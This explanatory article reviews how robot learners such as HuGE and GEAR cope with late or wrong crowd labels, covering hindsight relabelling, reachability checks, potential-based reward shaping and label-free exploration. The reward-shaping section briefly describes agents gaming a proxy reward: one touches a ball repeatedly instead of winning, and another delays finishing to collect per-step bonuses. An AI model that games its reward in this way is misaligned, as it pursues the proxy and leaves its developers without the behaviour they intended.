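Late or wrong labels can do little harm if the goal is a state that the learner can reach and recognise, such as an open microwave door. Labels can then guide exploration while the policy learns from its own movements, so a late or wrong label mostly wastes time. This protection is lost when the labels define what is good, as they do for most chatbot answers.

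### How Human Guided Exploration works

A reward defines which behaviour is best and leads the policy towards it. A reward model fitted to preference labels does both, so labelling mistakes can leave the policy pursuing the wrong thing. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), Torne and colleagues separated these two roles. The developer supplies the goal, for example as a picture of the finished task, and the workers' labels only guide the search for it.

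Training repeats these steps:

1. A worker sees the goal and two states the robot has already visited, and clicks on the state that is nearer the goal. A third button is for "I don't know".
2. A neural network learns from the clicks to estimate a distance, $d$, from any state to the goal.
3. The system picks one of the visited states, usually one with a small $d$.
4. The robot heads for that state, then moves at random for a while to see what lies beyond it.
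5. The system relabels the robot's path as a demonstration of how to reach the place where it ended. This is called hindsight relabelling.
6. The policy learns by imitating these demonstrations.

The second step uses the Bradley-Terry model with $-d$ as each state's score, so nearer states score higher.

The third step picks state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d(s)}$, where $\alpha$ sets how far the system trusts the estimated distances. Suppose the robot has visited three states at distances 1, 2 and 3. With $\alpha = 1$, it picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With $\alpha = 3$, it picks the nearest 95% of the time, and with $\alpha = 0$ it ignores the labels and picks all three equally often. (The HuGE paper's printed formula for fitting the distances lacks the minus sign, but its text treats a small $d$ as near, as here.)

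Hindsight relabelling protects the policy. If a robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, its path is still a correct record of how to get to the hall. Any later state on the path can serve as the goal for any earlier one, so a path of 20 moves contains 210 such examples, none of which depends on a worker's label. If workers wrongly click on a cupboard as nearer the goal than the door, the robot makes wasted trips to the cupboard and learns how to get there, but it doesn't learn to treat the cupboard as the goal.

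Late labels do little harm for a similar reason. If nobody answered within 30 seconds, Torne and colleagues' system skipped the questions and kept using its existing distance model. In one test, the researchers stopped updating that model when a simulated agent had reached only the second of four rooms. The agent still learned to reach the goal in the last room, though more slowly.

An earlier method had people pick the state to explore from, without fitting a distance model to their choices. HuGE fits such a model, which continues to guide exploration between answers. In Torne and colleagues' tests, HuGE needed 40% fewer labels than the earlier method when people answered every 15 or 100 attempts, and 59% fewer when they answered every 500. At the 500-attempt interval, the earlier method failed in three of four runs.

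### How much does separating them help?

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks with scripted labels and four runs per method. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end of training, so lower is better. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | Reward model fitted to labels | The script's own reward | Hindsight relabelling without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
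| Cross four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.15 |
| Cross a large maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Push a puck past walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Open three things in a kitchen | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 | 11.72 |
| Stack blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Build a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 | 12.87 |

HuGE did much better than a policy trained on a reward model, but wrong labels explain only part of the gap. On the last four tasks, a policy trained directly on the script's reward, which had no labelling errors, did about as badly as the reward-model policy. HuGE's lead on those tasks must come mainly from better exploration and more efficient use of experience. The two navigation tasks are better evidence that errors in a fitted reward do harm, because the script's reward worked there but the reward model didn't.

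The researchers also added random noise to the distances that the script used to answer questions about the four rooms. The start was about 1.6 units from the goal, and neighbouring rooms were about 0.5 apart. They tested a noise level of 1. If that means each distance had its own noise with a standard deviation of 1, the script would have put two states a room apart in the wrong order about 36% of the time. At this level, the distance model scored three separate places as close to the goal, only one of them correctly. HuGE explored around all three and still learned to reach the goal, but took longer.

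That noise was random. Torne and colleagues didn't test a mistake that most workers share, which would keep sending the robot to the same wrong place.

### A crowd and two real robots

In the crowd experiment mentioned earlier, 109 people gave 2,678 labels while a simulated robot arm learned to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet, in that order. The system requested 20 labels after every 50 attempts. The arm learned faster with the crowd's labels than with labels from a script that used a simple distance formula, perhaps because people noticed signs of progress that the formula didn't measure. It also did better with the crowd's labels than with 1,670 labels from four people.

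Torne and colleagues conclude that a wider variety of labellers doesn't harm performance. Their result supports that, but it doesn't show that variety helps, because the larger group also supplied 60% more labels. The labellers were unpaid acquaintances of the research team, and nearly three-quarters had a degree, so they probably took more care than anonymous workers paid by the task.

The team then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with one person labelling each:

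| Task | Labels | Robot time | Average time between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up socks and put them in place | About 130 | 20 hours | 9 minutes |
| Draw the letter U | 150 | 6 hours | 2.4 minutes |

The paper's appendix gives about 30 hours for the socks. These runs show that very occasional labels can be enough, but they don't test disagreement between labellers. The arm also started with five imperfect demonstrations per task. Later moments in a demonstration are usually nearer the goal than earlier ones, so the researchers used pairs of moments as extra comparisons that nobody had to label. A 12-step drawing gives at least 66 of these, so five would give at least 330, more than twice as many as the person supplied.

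### Labels or robot time?

More frequent labelling shortens training but uses more labels in total. Torne and colleagues found this when they asked for labels after every 1, 15, 100 or 500 attempts at crossing the four rooms. The agent needed fewer steps to succeed when labels were more frequent, because each new direction came sooner. Balsells and colleagues found the same trade-off with GEAR.

The better choice depends on whether labels or attempts are scarcer. Simulated attempts cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to use fewer labels. Buying more labels makes sense with a real robot, which is slow and needs supervision. If a label costs 9 cents, about what GEAR's did, and an hour of robot time costs $20, then 200 extra labels cost $18 and are worth buying if they save an hour.

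Asking many questions at once has little benefit. In the four-room test, five labels per round led to success about as quickly as 20 or 100 did, but a single label per round was much worse.

### Robots that nobody resets

HuGE assumes that each attempt starts from the same position. In the real-robot runs, a mechanism pulled the socks back to their corners and the arm followed a script to erase the drawing board, but many tasks have no such way to reset automatically.

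Without resets, HuGE can get trapped. Suppose a robot arm has pushed a bowl into a corner. The arm's records include many states with the bowl close to the goal, and the labels correctly rank them as promising, but the policy hasn't learned to get the bowl out of the corner. HuGE would keep choosing states the arm can't reach.

GEAR adds a check that the chosen state is reachable. A second model estimates how often the robot has gone from a state like the current one to each candidate. GEAR drops candidates that fall below a threshold, then uses the workers' labels to choose among the rest. If no candidate passes, the robot moves at random. Once it reaches the goal, the starting position becomes its new goal, so it practises in both directions without anyone putting things back.

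In simulation, GEAR learned all four tasks that Balsells and colleagues tried and did much better than HuGE. On a pushing task, it also reached a much larger share of the states it chose. But its performance depended heavily on the threshold, and both looser and stricter settings did worse.

GEAR's two real-robot runs each began with about ten demonstrations. The wheeled robot then received 453 labels from 40 workers over eight hours, about one a minute, and the arm received 200 from 22 workers over one hour, one every 18 seconds. Training didn't have to wait for any particular worker, and nobody gave more than a small part of the guidance. But these workers had passed the screening described earlier, so the runs test how training handles scattered labels more than how it handles careless ones. A person also had to nudge the arm's object out of a corner roughly every 30 minutes.

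### Do wrong labels only slow learning?

Torne and colleagues argue that wrong or missing labels make exploration worse, but that the policy still converges to the best solution. Their claim is true only under certain conditions.

The system must have a realistic chance of selecting every useful state. The formula never gives a visited state a probability of exactly zero, but it can come very close. Suppose the robot has visited 1,000 states and only one of them leads to the goal. If wrong labels place that state 10 units further away than all the others, the system will pick it about once in 22 million attempts with $\alpha = 1$, and about once in 2,700 with $\alpha = 0.1$. A robot that makes a few hundred attempts a day will eventually recover in the second case but, in practice, never in the first. Developers can prevent this by ignoring the labels on a fixed share of attempts. If one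 attempt in ten starts from a state chosen at random, the system will pick the crucial state at least once per 10,000 attempts on average.

GEAR's reachability check weakens the guarantee further, because it gives some states no chance at all. If it wrongly rules out the only way forward, better labels won't help until the check's estimate changes.

The learning method also has to find the best route from the paths it collects, and hindsight relabelling can treat lucky successes as good examples. Suppose a robot tries two routes to a door 50 times each. The careful route works 90% of the time and the shortcut 10%, so the robot reaches the door 45 times by the careful route and five times by the shortcut. A policy that imitates those 50 successes takes the shortcut 10% of the time and reaches the door on 82% of attempts, compared with 90% if it always took the careful route.

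More rounds of practice would fix this simple example, but not every case. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that methods of this kind find the best policy when each action always has the same result. Under some further conditions, they stay close to the best policy when there is a little randomness. With more randomness, a tiny change in the odds can suddenly change how often the policy reaches its goal. Perfect labels wouldn't solve this problem, because the labels don't affect what the policy learns from a path. The proofs leave out neural networks and limited data, so they don't cover a real robot.

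Hindsight relabelling is still in use, for example in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026). A robot attempts a task at the highest quality it has learned, and the system relabels each successful attempt with the quality it achieved. Repeating this extends the range of quality the robot can produce. But the method needs a way to score the attempts, and if the scores came from workers' labels, the workers' mistakes would again affect the policy.

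Further practice can't undo every mistake. In the drawing task, every wrong stroke stayed on the board and made the rest of the attempt less useful, so the researchers kept exploration short. A label that sends a robot towards a staircase could lead to damage as well as wasted time. Balsells and colleagues list unsafe exploration among GEAR's limitations.

Finally, HuGE needs a goal that is a state, such as "the microwave is open". It does not suit "run gracefully", which depends on the whole movement, and it suits text even less. Relabelling in hindsight turns a bad summary into a perfect demonstration of how to write that summary. Nothing in the policy's own experience shows that another summary would have been better, so that information has to come from the labels, and wrong labels change the goal the policy is trained towards.

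### Adding labels to a reward that is already right

Some tasks have a trustworthy reward that comes too rarely to learn from, such as one point for winning a game. Developers can add extra rewards along the way, but careless ones change the task. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

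In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of hint avoids this. Give each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it looks, and reward the change in that score:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ignoring the discount, a move from a state scored 2 to one scored 5 earns 3 points and moving back loses 3, so the agent gains nothing by returning to where it started. Over a whole attempt the hints add up to a constant that the agent can't influence, so the best policy stays the same however wrong the scores are.

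Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply this to progress scores from a language model, and the same argument would cover scores fitted to workers' labels. They conclude that bad scores "can only slow learning". In a three-state example, the best policy stayed the same even when misleading scores were 10 to 20 times as large as the true reward. They found the best policy by comparing all four possible policies, so the example doesn't show how long a learner would take to find it.

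Their guarantee fails when an agent working through a list of subgoals moves to the next one. Their formula measures both states against the old subgoal, so the hints no longer cancel. Measuring the later state against the new subgoal would fix this. Labels that arrive during training cause a related problem because they change $\Phi$. The hints still cancel if the system always scores a state with the version of $\Phi$ in use when the agent reached it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that hints in other forms lack this guarantee. For example, a bonus for every step can teach an agent to delay finishing.

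All of this depends on having a true reward. In *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024), language models compared states in simple grid worlds, and the agent's only reward was the change in a score fitted to those comparisons. On tasks with locked doors, the agent learned well from models that ranked at least 89% of pairs correctly. With models that ranked only 54–65% correctly, every method that relied on their labels failed. Changes in the score add up to the score itself, so without a true reward the agent was aiming for whichever states the labels ranked highly.

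Ordinary chatbot training has the same problem. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the main reward is a model fitted to preference labels. Well-formed hints don't change which policy is best for that reward, so any mistakes in the reward still affect the policy.

Language models can benefit from workers' labels when a task ends with a reliable check. If a set of tests decides whether a program works, workers could label half-finished programs as more or less promising without changing what counts as success. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for language-model agents graded at the end of a task, provided the labels always give the last state a score of zero. Its experiments didn't use such labels, so how much they help is unknown.

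### Late labels that show a robot what to do

*CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026) made late labels useful in a different way. The researchers recorded a robot arm's demonstrations of five tasks. Later, 47 people, most of whom had never used a robot arm, went through key moments in the recordings on a website and moved a virtual arm to show other good positions the real arm could have aimed for next. People supplied the actions themselves, so these aren't preference labels.

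Late answers did no harm because each applied to a recorded moment. The arm's success rate rose from 38.7% with one good position for each moment to 74.2% with ten. When random variations on the original position replaced people's answers, the success rate was only 43.3%.

Wrong answers were a bigger problem, because the policy imitated them directly. A researcher checked every submission and accepted between 51% and 98% of them, depending on the task. For the same robot time, the crowd's answers helped one kind of policy more than extra expert demonstrations did, but reaching the same performance took about 1.5 times as much human work. HuGE doesn't need a researcher to check submissions, but its labels contain less information.

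Other projects use a few human judgements to steer exploration, though they have mostly tested this with simulated labels. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback to get exploration started, and includes one real navigation test with human feedback. *COLLIE* (2026) helps simulated robots discover new skills while avoiding unsafe areas. On one task, its score for safe ground covered averaged 1,333 with 40 labels and 801 with ten, and the results with ten varied enormously. *COLLIE* also coped with random labels near the edges of unsafe areas, where people are most likely to be unsure. That test gives little evidence of how it would handle a labeller who marks the middle of an unsafe area as safe.

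### Do people need to guide exploration at all?

Some learners explore well without guidance. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave simulated agents one example of the finished task and had them attempt it every time. The agents received no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. They learned to move the arm, then to push objects, and finally to pick them up. They did better than agents that practised on a range of goals chosen by people.

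Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. At first, the agent represents nearly every state as similar to the goal. States lose that similarity as the agent visits them without finding the goal, so it moves on to places it hasn't tried. After it succeeds, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent returns to them.

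The drawback is that the first success took many attempts, on average between about 3,200 and 15,900 across Liu and colleagues' four tasks. At one minute per attempt, a real robot would need 53 to 265 hours to succeed once, and longer to succeed reliably. A few hundred labels take little time to collect by comparison, so they are worth collecting if they shorten the search.

Those labels can also come from a model. In *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024), a language model picks which visited state to explore from, the decision that workers' labels guide in HuGE. In *Imagine, Verify, Execute*, Lee, Ekpo and Liu (2025) used a model that understands images to direct a robot's exploration. By their measure, the states it visited were 4.1 to 7.8 times as diverse as those reached by standard reinforcement learning methods. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues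 (2026) had a coding agent learn robot tasks by exploring, without demonstrations of the actions. It learned precise insertion and long tasks for mobile robots, and beat the previous best results in unfamiliar scenes.

Guiding exploration is a good task to give a model, because a wrong suggestion usually wastes only robot time. People's judgement matters more in choosing the goal and marking what is unsafe, because mistakes there can do lasting harm.
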